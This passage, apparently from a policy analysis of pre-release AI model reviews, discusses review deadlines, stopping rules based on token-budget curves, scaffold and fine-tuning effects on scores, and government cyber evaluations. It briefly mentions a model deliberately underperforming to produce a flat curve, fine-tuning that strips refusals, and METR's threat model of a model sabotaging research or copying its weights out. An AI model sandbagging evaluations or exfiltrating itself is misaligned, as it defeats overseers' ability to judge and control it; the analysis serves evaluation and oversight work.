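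They also acknowledge the drawbacks. The developer has to assign employees to supervise the testers for longer, and the release may slip. The model may also change so much during those 20 days that the testers study something different from what the public gets. Rechecking the main results on the final checkpoint, as AISI did with Opus 4.6, partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't help much if the developer makes its largest changes in the last week.

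Anthropic has proposed a way to protect testers' time without setting a number of days. Its policy framework for governments (Anthropic, 2026) would require large developers to bring in a qualified independent evaluator regularly. Under one enforcement option, an agency could find a violation if the evaluator lacked "sufficient time and/or access to conduct a high-integrity evaluation". The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. To limit the agency's discretion, lawmakers could restrict it to a short list of violations and require it to go to court.

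This would give developers a reason to offer enough time, but developer and evaluator could disagree about how much was sufficient, and the agency might settle the matter only after the model was already public. Anthropic gave AISI three working days with Opus 4.6 four months before it published the framework. It is hard to say whether that would count as a violation, since AISI did produce findings in the time it had, whereas it would clearly violate a 20-day minimum.

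Third Way, a US think tank, wants reviewers to have more power as well. It calls for mandatory vetting and would bar the release of any model that fails. A guaranteed minimum review time matters more under such a rule, because an error would either let a dangerous model go out with official approval or keep a harmless one off the market.

Sacks's side argues for short reviews because releases are speeding up, but the faster pace can also support longer reviews. Koser, quoted in R&D World, says the pace is exactly why the US needs voluntary agreements to "measure progress, measure the risk". If a new model arrives every seven weeks, a reviewer who skips one will soon be judging the next with outdated information.

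### Stopping on evidence

A fixed deadline gives every model the same review time. Testers might find within three days that a minor update can do nothing new, while a model with surprising skills might still be improving on their tasks after six weeks. Ending the review based on evidence would shorten it for the first model and extend it for the second. It would also give developers a reason to supply plenty of computing power, a stable checkpoint and their best scaffold, since these would help the review finish sooner.

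AISI has developed much of the method, though to measure models properly rather than to decide when reviews should end. It runs models at a range of token budgets and tracks overall success, reliability, efficiency and "reach", meaning the hardest tasks a model can complete. A stopping rule could be based on these measurements.

1. Before testing, the reviewer chooses a set of tasks, a scaffold, a danger threshold and the smallest rise in the score that will count as a real improvement.
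2. The reviewer runs every task several times at a low token budget, reads the failures and fixes any that the test set-up caused.
3. The reviewer raises the budget, for example tenfold, and plots the new success rate on the capability curve.
4. If the curve has crossed the danger threshold, the review ends, and the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. If the curve is below the threshold and has gone flat, the review ends and the model can go out.
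6. If the curve is below the threshold but still rising, the reviewer returns to step 3.

Writing S(B) for the success rate at a budget of B tokens, D for the danger threshold and ε for the smallest rise that counts, the two stopping conditions are

dangerous: S(B) ≥ D

flat: S(B) < D and S(B) − S(B ÷ 10) < ε

The table gives an invented example with a danger threshold of 50% and a smallest meaningful rise of 2 percentage points.

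| Token budget per attempt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 million | 24% | 30% | 22% |
| 100 million | 25% | 52% | 34% |
| Decision | Stop, flat | Stop, dangerous | Keep testing |

A review with a single budget of 1 million tokens would have given all three models the same score. At 100 million, Model A has stopped improving and Model B has crossed the threshold. Model C is still gaining 12 points with every tenfold increase, and at that rate it would cross 50% at roughly 2 billion tokens.

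A reviewer needs many attempts to conclude that a curve is flat. If each attempt can run up to the larger of two budgets, the rise between the budgets is the share of attempts that first succeed between them. If none of 60 independent attempts does so, the reviewer can rule out only a rise of more than about 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rise of 2 points would take about 150 attempts, all long and expensive.

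#### The minimum informative budget

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more computation. This is the smallest budget at which a low score reflects the model's limits and not just the budget's. For Model A, it would be about 10 million tokens. Testing with 1 million would miss most of the model's ability, while testing with 100 million would add almost nothing.

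Looking at reach as well as average success helps reviewers avoid missing a rare but important result. Suppose a larger budget lets a model finish one more task out of 100, and that task is a very long attack. The average rises by only one percentage point, which the rule above would treat as flat, but that attack may be the result that matters most.

The minimum informative budget also depends on the model. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so a budget that was large enough last year may be too small now. A reviewer can recognise the right budget only by exceeding it, as with Model A, where the reviewer had to use 100 million tokens to learn that 10 million were enough. AISI is therefore working on ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but it still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

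#### Curves that keep rising

The main objection to stopping on evidence is that some curves may not flatten within any budget a reviewer can afford. AISI points to a test by the research group Epoch in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and made progress that earlier models could not. Time can also run out, since a model writing 100 tokens a second without a break would need about 116 days to write a billion. Reading is faster, and much of a token budget goes on it, but a single long attempt could still outlast a 30-day window.

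The way the model spends its tokens matters too. A reviewer can put them all into one long attempt or spread them over many short ones and count a success if any of them works. With the second method, the success rate after k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would score 64% with 20 attempts and 95% with 60. For any task the model can do at all, this curve keeps climbing towards 100%, so a rule based on it would stop only near the top. Yet it may be the right curve for a hacker, who can try many times and see at once which attempt got in. A reviewer has to decide how many tries a real attacker would get and fix that number in advance.

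A flat curve doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since fine-tuning or a better scaffold might still raise the score, and a model that deliberately underperforms would produce the same curve. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the scores of all the models AISI ran levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation does little where a model can't check its own work. In such fields the rule would end a review quickly, though users might still find another way to get more out of the model.

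Someone also has to set the danger threshold, and AISI has not proposed one. Khan warns that whoever defines a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, and that a public agency that relies on developers to help write its tests may end up enforcing the industry's preferences. If the threshold were secret, a developer could not tell how close its model was to failing. De Mooy notes that export-control rules have for decades stated publicly the encryption strength or computer performance that triggers them, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. AI reviewers could likewise publish a danger threshold and keep their assessment methods secret.

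An evidence rule therefore still needs a spending limit or a final date for models like Model C. Without one, it would be the open-ended review that Sacks and Lekas want to prevent. If a model's curve is still rising when the review reaches the limit, lawmakers have to choose between release and further delay. They face the same choice under a fixed deadline, but under an evidence rule they would at least know how steep the curve was.

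### Harm before the review begins

All three approaches assume that the danger starts with release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) disputes this. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the main risk is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company.

METR describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the weights, and no release review would stop them from using the model. Employees could misuse a model that few outsiders know exists. The model itself could also pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights out of the company's computers. This could begin during training.

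Theft is especially hard to reverse. A company can end internal misuse by switching off access and can withdraw a model from public service, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the weights. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens, which researchers have to secure long before anyone uses them.

This makes the start date of a release review more important than its length. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, starts using it for its own research the next day and gives it to reviewers on 1 June. A 90-day review would then end almost six months after the internal risks began, and the company could keep using the model throughout. A two-week test before the internal rollout would do more to address those risks than three months of testing before the public release.

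METR recommends that, before training a model, developers forecast what it will be able to do, and that at a minimum they test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also calls for better security, monitoring of internal use, public rules on when to disclose dangerous abilities, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It wants these measures in addition to testing before release, which it considers "likely a necessary measure" because such testing can prevent harm by outside users, including cybercrime.

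In their 2026 proposals, OpenAI and Anthropic accept part of this. OpenAI wants independent assessors to periodically review highly capable models in internal use, in addition to the review before release. Anthropic would require a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model substantially riskier than the ones it sells. Six months is a long time when releases are seven weeks apart, and Anthropic says reports may need to become more frequent if progress speeds up.

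### The questions that divide the three views

All sides can accept that users find abilities that reviewers missed, but they disagree about what this implies. People who favour a short deadline take a large elicitation gap to show that real use teaches more than private testing, while those who favour a guaranteed minimum take it to show that testers had to stop too early. The size of the gap therefore cannot settle on its own how long a review should last, although a very small gap would make long reviews hard to justify.

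It matters more whether extra days would have narrowed the gap between the capabilities found in the review and those found after release. If a later success came from a scaffold invented after the review, three more weeks would probably have changed nothing. If it came from a larger token budget or from fixing a broken tool, the reviewers could have found it themselves. Supporters of an evidence rule would add that the answer varies by model, and that a capability curve can show which case applies.

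A deadline may also change the decision. Reviewers running out of time might skip checks or approve a model they have doubts about, but they might also just work faster and waste less of the developer's time. US drug regulators have worked to deadlines since the 1990s, so their record offers some evidence.

The case for learning from use depends heavily on whether a developer can undo a mistake. A company can restrict a hosted model within hours, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Someone could reasonably support a two-week deadline for the hosted model and a much longer review for the open-weight one.

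The last disagreement is over the effects of a delay. Sacks objects that it loses ground to China. Users also lose whatever good the model would have done in those weeks. Ball and Frazier show that waiting can have benefits, because hospitals and election offices can use the time to repair their systems. But the extra weeks protect them only if someone tells them what to repair, and under the US order the government and the developer together choose who hears early.

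## How much capability appears after release

In published comparisons, a better scaffold has raised a model's score by between zero and about 30 percentage points, and further training has nearly doubled the scores of some open-weight models. Most of these figures come from comparing two set-ups at about the same time, so they show how much a weak test can miss but are little evidence of how quickly users would find the missed capabilities after release.

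### Better scaffolds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training run. They covered tools such as web browsers, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Because researchers had tried these techniques on different benchmarks, the team converted every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

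compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the amount of computation used to train the model. C′ is the amount it would take to train a model that scores equally well without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique raises the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the computation would.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used about 20 times as much training computation. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, so many more people could afford it than could afford to train a frontier model. Some other techniques needed no training but made each answer about a hundred times more expensive.

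Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had to piece their estimates together from other people's papers, so they have little confidence in any single one. The gains are often narrow. One method of training models to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on that skill and none on many other language tests. Unlike prompts and scaffolds, many of the tool and data techniques change a model's weights. The figures compare a model with and without a technique, so they don't show how quickly models improve after release.

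Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Their simple scaffold gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%.

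That 29-point difference has several causes. The best scaffolds typically allow more computation and often include prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, so the two scores may not come from the same weights. The higher score dates from 2024, within about six months of the first version's release.

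Pimpale and colleagues also forecast how the best models would score in January 2026 with a simple scaffold and with the strongest ones. The forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They think the gap is smaller on Cybench because people have made much less effort to raise scores there. A small gap in a dangerous field may therefore mean only that few people have tried to build better scaffolds for it.

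### The GAIA comparison

Pimpale and colleagues compared their own scaffold with an entry on a public leaderboard, where many things differed at once. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled test and published the hypotheses in advance. GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models tried 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each question under each of three scaffolds:

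- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, which divides the work between a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that checks progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out.

A software fault spoiled some of the Anthropic models' runs, mostly under the two planning scaffolds. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold, first excluding the faulty runs and then counting them as failures.

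| Model | Level 1, faulty runs removed | Level 2, faulty runs removed | Level 2, faulty runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The choice of scaffold made the largest difference for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where the model scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Among the Anthropic models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of the three. The choice of scaffold barely changed GPT-5.5's scores at either level.

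The scaffolds also had different tools. The planning scaffolds shared one set, while ReAct had a different kind of web browsing tool and no text editor. In Starace's statistical analysis, the two planning scaffolds helped Opus by almost the same amount, so nearly all of Opus's gap is between them and ReAct, the scaffold with different tools. Better tools could explain some of the 28 points attributed to planning in the headline result.

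Starace tested models that were already public and did not retrain them. All three scaffolds existed at the time, so the results show what a reviewer could miss by choosing only one. Starace recommends running at least one alternative, which would reveal whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold.

### Whether scaffolds now matter less

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) provides the best evidence that scaffolds may add little. METR compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, with its general-purpose scaffolds, using the same models and token budgets. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had been public for under three months and GPT-5 for about six months.

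Neither of the specialised scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, clearly lengthened the tasks that its model could complete. When METR resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's own scaffold, Triframe, in 14.5%. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens with Claude Code, and the preliminary result barely changed.

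Some software developers find this hard to believe. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in real-world coding came from Claude Code and Codex, and criticises METR for leaving them out of its main measurements. METR replied under the post that it had tested both. The two sides could both be right about different uses, because programmers usually check and correct these tools as they work, while METR's tests run unsupervised. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a test by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply.

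Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks, using a public leaderboard that records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several benchmarks. After they accounted for cost and for differences between benchmarks, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as a general one for about a hundredth of the price. But on GAIA, one specialised scaffold improved some models' results and worsened others'. The data cover too short a period to show whether scaffolds have become more or less important.

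The same unevenness appears in biology. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tested models on risky biological design tasks with and without tools. With tools, Claude Fable 5's risk score rose by 0.47 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 0.21, while two other models' scores fell very slightly. Fable 5 refused 87 of the 90 tasks. If tools made it refuse less often, some of its gain would reflect a weaker safeguard rather than a new skill.

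METR's result shows only that a reviewer with a decent coding scaffold may lose little by not using the developer's own. It would be risky to assume the same about web research or biology, and there is no good evidence that scaffolds in general now matter less.

### Further training

OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models before it released them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They further trained a near-final checkpoint of the larger model in biology and in hacking, then compared it with the model before this training and with OpenAI's hosted model o3.

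In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it would not answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. Other gains came from greater skill, including better use of a web browser. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it was one point ahead.

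Training in hacking did much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Three other approaches, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, each added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the model's main weaknesses were general, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising ideas too soon, and training on hacking problems did not fix these.

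According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field even after this training. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The group's conclusion supported the decision to release the weights.

The study predicts what outsiders might achieve, but it can't show what they actually did. Wallace and colleagues admit that they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training datasets. Their hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker with better data could do more, and attackers have had more than a year since the release to collect it.

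Outside groups have already achieved large gains in ordinary programming. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compares Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with three fine-tuned versions. Alibaba released the original in April 2025 and the paper appeared in October 2026, so these gains came within 18 months. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that each version solved under four scaffolds.

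| Version | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

Under OpenHands, a scaffold that many groups use to collect training data, each version gained 21 to 25 points. Thangarajah and colleagues ran the original model themselves but took the three higher OpenHands scores from other reports, so differences in testing may explain some of the gain. They ran all the tests under the other scaffolds themselves, and most of those gains were still large.

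The gains did not always carry over to another scaffold. SWE-Lego did worse than the original under OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the model's command format. Under mini-swe-agent, the same version solved more than four times as many problems as the original. A reviewer who tested only with OpenCode would have concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the model. Reviewers therefore have to try different combinations of training and scaffold to find out what outsiders can get from an open-weight model.

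Developers sometimes try to limit such gains by removing dangerous material from the training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that this may not be enough for open models trained on DNA and protein sequences, because researchers could recover harmful knowledge from them with common techniques. OpenAI also roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

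### Discoveries by users

Some abilities become known only because someone asks the right question. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials, such as x² + 3xy, to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, the map has an inverse near every point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses the original map everywhere.

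Fable's work led to a map in three dimensions that meets the condition but has no such inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with a computer proof checker on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The mathematician Terence Tao observes that the example is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on his blog What's new, 2026).

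Fable was already public before its forced withdrawal on 12 June, so the discovery came at least five weeks after release. The discovery doesn't measure the elicitation gap, because that would require an earlier attempt by Fable at the same problem. A reviewer could hardly have picked this question from the thousands still open in mathematics, but could have given Fable a sample of open problems whose answers are easy to check. Even one success would have been a warning that users would find more.

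The new records for factoring RSA numbers depended more on engineering. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors, and the public record had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) describes two new records in one month. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

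Reviewers could have foreseen much of this by giving an agent the same open-source program and measuring how much faster the agent made it run. They would have found it harder to guess how much spare hardware users had, or that two users would choose this project. A test of programming skill would have shown the ability but not the threat it posed to encryption keys.

Spending can also lead to discoveries that look like new abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious software flaws reported by 21 organisations, including those that used the model. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

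Epoch AI warns that the rise may partly reflect the extra spending, because older models were already good at finding flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos's ability. Recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code is probably easier than finding it in a large program. Still, if AISLE is right, some of this ability was available earlier, but few people had paid to use it on such a scale.

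Alpöge and Weis both work for Anthropic, and the Glasswing companies had its support, so none of these cases involved an ordinary member of the public. People like them might have made the same discoveries before release if someone had asked them to try. Outsiders would still matter when they had ideas that nobody at the company would have, but these three cases are weak evidence of how often that happens.

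### The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's results in AISI's tests improved within weeks, so the model at first appears to have become much better at hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model finished The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. It never finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

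In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities", but AISI used a newer checkpoint for the second test. The token budget can't explain the improvement, since AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt both times.

Epoch AI explains that Anthropic gave the stronger version to its Glasswing partners on 7 April, while the weaker one was an early internal checkpoint. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reports that partners received the newer version. They already had the stronger model when AISI published its results for the weaker one, so the month or so between the two reports doesn't show how fast the model improved in use.

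Ten attempts are also too few to measure the improvement precisely, and the results on both tasks would not be very surprising even if the newer checkpoint were no better. The two checkpoints together had nine successes in 20 attempts at The Last Ones. If they were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of those nine about 18% of the time by chance. On Cooling Tower, where Epoch AI gives every other model's record as zero out of ten, an equally good newer checkpoint would get all three successes about 11% of the time.

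Other tests make it more likely that the two versions really differ. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI's first report also suggests why a modest improvement could have had such a visible effect. The early version got stuck on the ordinary computer network in Cooling Tower, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A model somewhat better at ordinary hacking might get through that network and complete the rest.

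AISI would have to run both checkpoints with the same scaffold and budget, then rerun the older one with any improved methods, to separate the effect of new weights from that of better elicitation. Until someone does this, counting Cooling Tower as an ability that reviewers failed to elicit would be a mistake. It better supports testing the final checkpoint, because even a longer review of the early one could have underestimated the model that partners received.

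### Which results reach the public

Published results can overstate how much capability appears after release, because gains are more likely to be reported than unchanged performance. Suppose 100 teams retest a model, and ten find a gain of 20 points while 90 find no change. If only the ten publish, readers will see an average gain of 20 points when the true average is 2. METR's result for Claude Code and Codex is valuable partly because it is a published case of no clear gain.

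Leaderboards have a related problem, because people quote the highest score. If 20 equally good scaffolds each tried 500 problems and solved about half, the best would score up to about 4 points above the average by luck alone. This effect is far too small to explain the 29-point difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is nearly as large as the gaps for GPT-5.5 in Starace's test.

Secrecy can hide gains as well. A criminal group that finds a better way to use a model for hacking has good reason to keep it secret, and a company may treat its best scaffold as a trade secret. Published results could therefore exaggerate the typical gain and still omit the most dangerous ones.

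Even published studies often leave out the details needed to calculate a gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that test language models. Only 18.4% of those available in full gave the date of the test. Among full papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was turned on. If a later study gets a higher score, readers often can't tell how much time passed between the tests or whether the earlier one used the model's full abilities.

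### Testing the same weights again

The most useful measurement would be to save an exact copy of a model's weights on release day and retest the model at fixed intervals, such as after three, six and twelve months. METR periodically updates its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but mainly to add new models, and it has moved to a larger set of tasks. These updates are good for tracking progress from one model to the next, but they don't measure how much more people learn to get out of an existing model.

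At each date, testers would run the model twice. They would use the original set-up again, and then the best scaffold and methods available by that time:

gap after m months = best score at month m − score with the original set-up at month m

Rerunning the original set-up guards against false gains. If the developer changed its service or the testers changed how they graded answers, both scores would probably move together and the gap would stay about the same. Testers would also need a fixed spending limit for each round, with a separate series for larger token budgets to show how extra spending affected scores. Fine-tuned versions would need their own series too, because their weights would no longer match the original copy.

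The tasks would have to stay secret, since people could otherwise build scaffolds around the answers. They would also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completes all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of individual hacking tests every time, so testers could not use those tasks to measure a later gain. The set would also have to be large. If a model solves about half of 500 tasks, its scores in two independent rounds have to differ by roughly 6 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Using the same tasks in both rounds would help testers detect somewhat smaller changes.

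Anyone with enough hardware could start doing this with open-weight models now. For hosted models, the developer would have to keep old versions running and guarantee that the weights had not changed. Starace could not get such a guarantee for the Gemini preview model, which Google offers only under a general name.

The testers would also have to commit in advance to publishing every round, including those that found no gain. Regulators could then base a safety margin on how much similar models had improved after three or twelve months. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a margin in 2023, calling it a "safety buffer", but the studies since then don't show how large it should be.

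## Whether more review time would find more

Reviewers could find much of what a short review misses by spending more money, without more time. Extra days help mainly with work that has to happen in order, such as repairing a scaffold and then rerunning the tests. More money or time won't reliably produce an idea that nobody on the review team has had.

### Where a reviewer's days go

METR says that measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access, which for an unreleased model means adding access controls and debugging an unfamiliar interface. They choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. Then they launch about 1,000 scored runs, six for each task. The runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart some of them. Finally, several people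 check the runs that look like cheating.

If the runs take one working day out of ten, infinitely fast computers would shorten the work by only a tenth. AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 would have been too short for one such measurement. The EU's 20 business days would allow two to four.

Some reviewers lack staff more than time, and an extra month with a model doesn't help if nobody is free to test it. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon, and METR says it may skip releases because its capacity is limited.

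Access can matter more than time. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it relied on OpenAI's assurances, which it did not verify, that the company had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically and had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. If a developer withheld its best scaffold, testers might spend weeks rebuilding something the developer could have shared in an afternoon.

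### What larger token budgets reveal

The best evidence that reviews use too little compute on each attempt comes from hacking tests by AISI and the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each ran some of its private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Both compressed the older parts of each attempt's record.

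Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Extra weeks of testing at the smaller budget would probably not have revealed those successes.

The larger budget was fairly cheap. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. The version of AISI's hacking suite that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each would cost about $3,550 at the average price. Irregular usually paid up to $20 per attempt, but some of its hardest challenges cost nearly $100.

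Costs rise quickly after that, because AISI's success rates grow by about the same amount each time the budget doubles:

S(B) = S(B₀) + g × log₂(B ÷ B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two scores, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the gain per doubling stayed the same, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

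A later AISI study measured the effect of larger token budgets in time horizons, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is probably longer than any task the models attempted. When AISI described the suite in May 2026, the suite's longest task would have taken an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would have taken eight hours or more. AISI uses the 2.5-million limit to compare models over time partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

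The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the small budget, they would double about every 2.9 months with the large one. A regulator who used the small-budget trend to schedule reviews would space them too far apart.

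Simulated attacks on whole networks can use even more computation. McFadyen and colleagues plotted five models' progress through The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Three were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because the attack was too hard for it, and Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top. In their paper on these simulated networks, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues suggest that newer models use tokens more efficiently and have deeper specialist skills.

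### Where extra tokens add little

Hacking may be unusually responsive to larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues compared models' scores under each benchmark's usual published budget with their scores under a higher limit. The budget increases varied widely, so the last column gives each average gain in points per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Higher limit | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
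|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Under 0.1 |

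TerminalBench scores look almost flat in the fourth column only because the budget rose by barely a third, and they were still climbing for all six models when the tests stopped. Scores rose little on SWE-Bench Pro with nearly twice the tokens, or on HealthBench with 625 times as many. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

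Part of the difference comes from feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not. Hackers get this feedback automatically, because an attack either works or fails.

A different method, letting models submit revised answers, did help on HealthBench. It raised the share of successful attempts by 14.2 points, mostly within three submissions. But the study scored each attempt by its best answer, and models often made a good answer worse when they revised it. A patient who could not tell which answer was best would not get the full benefit.

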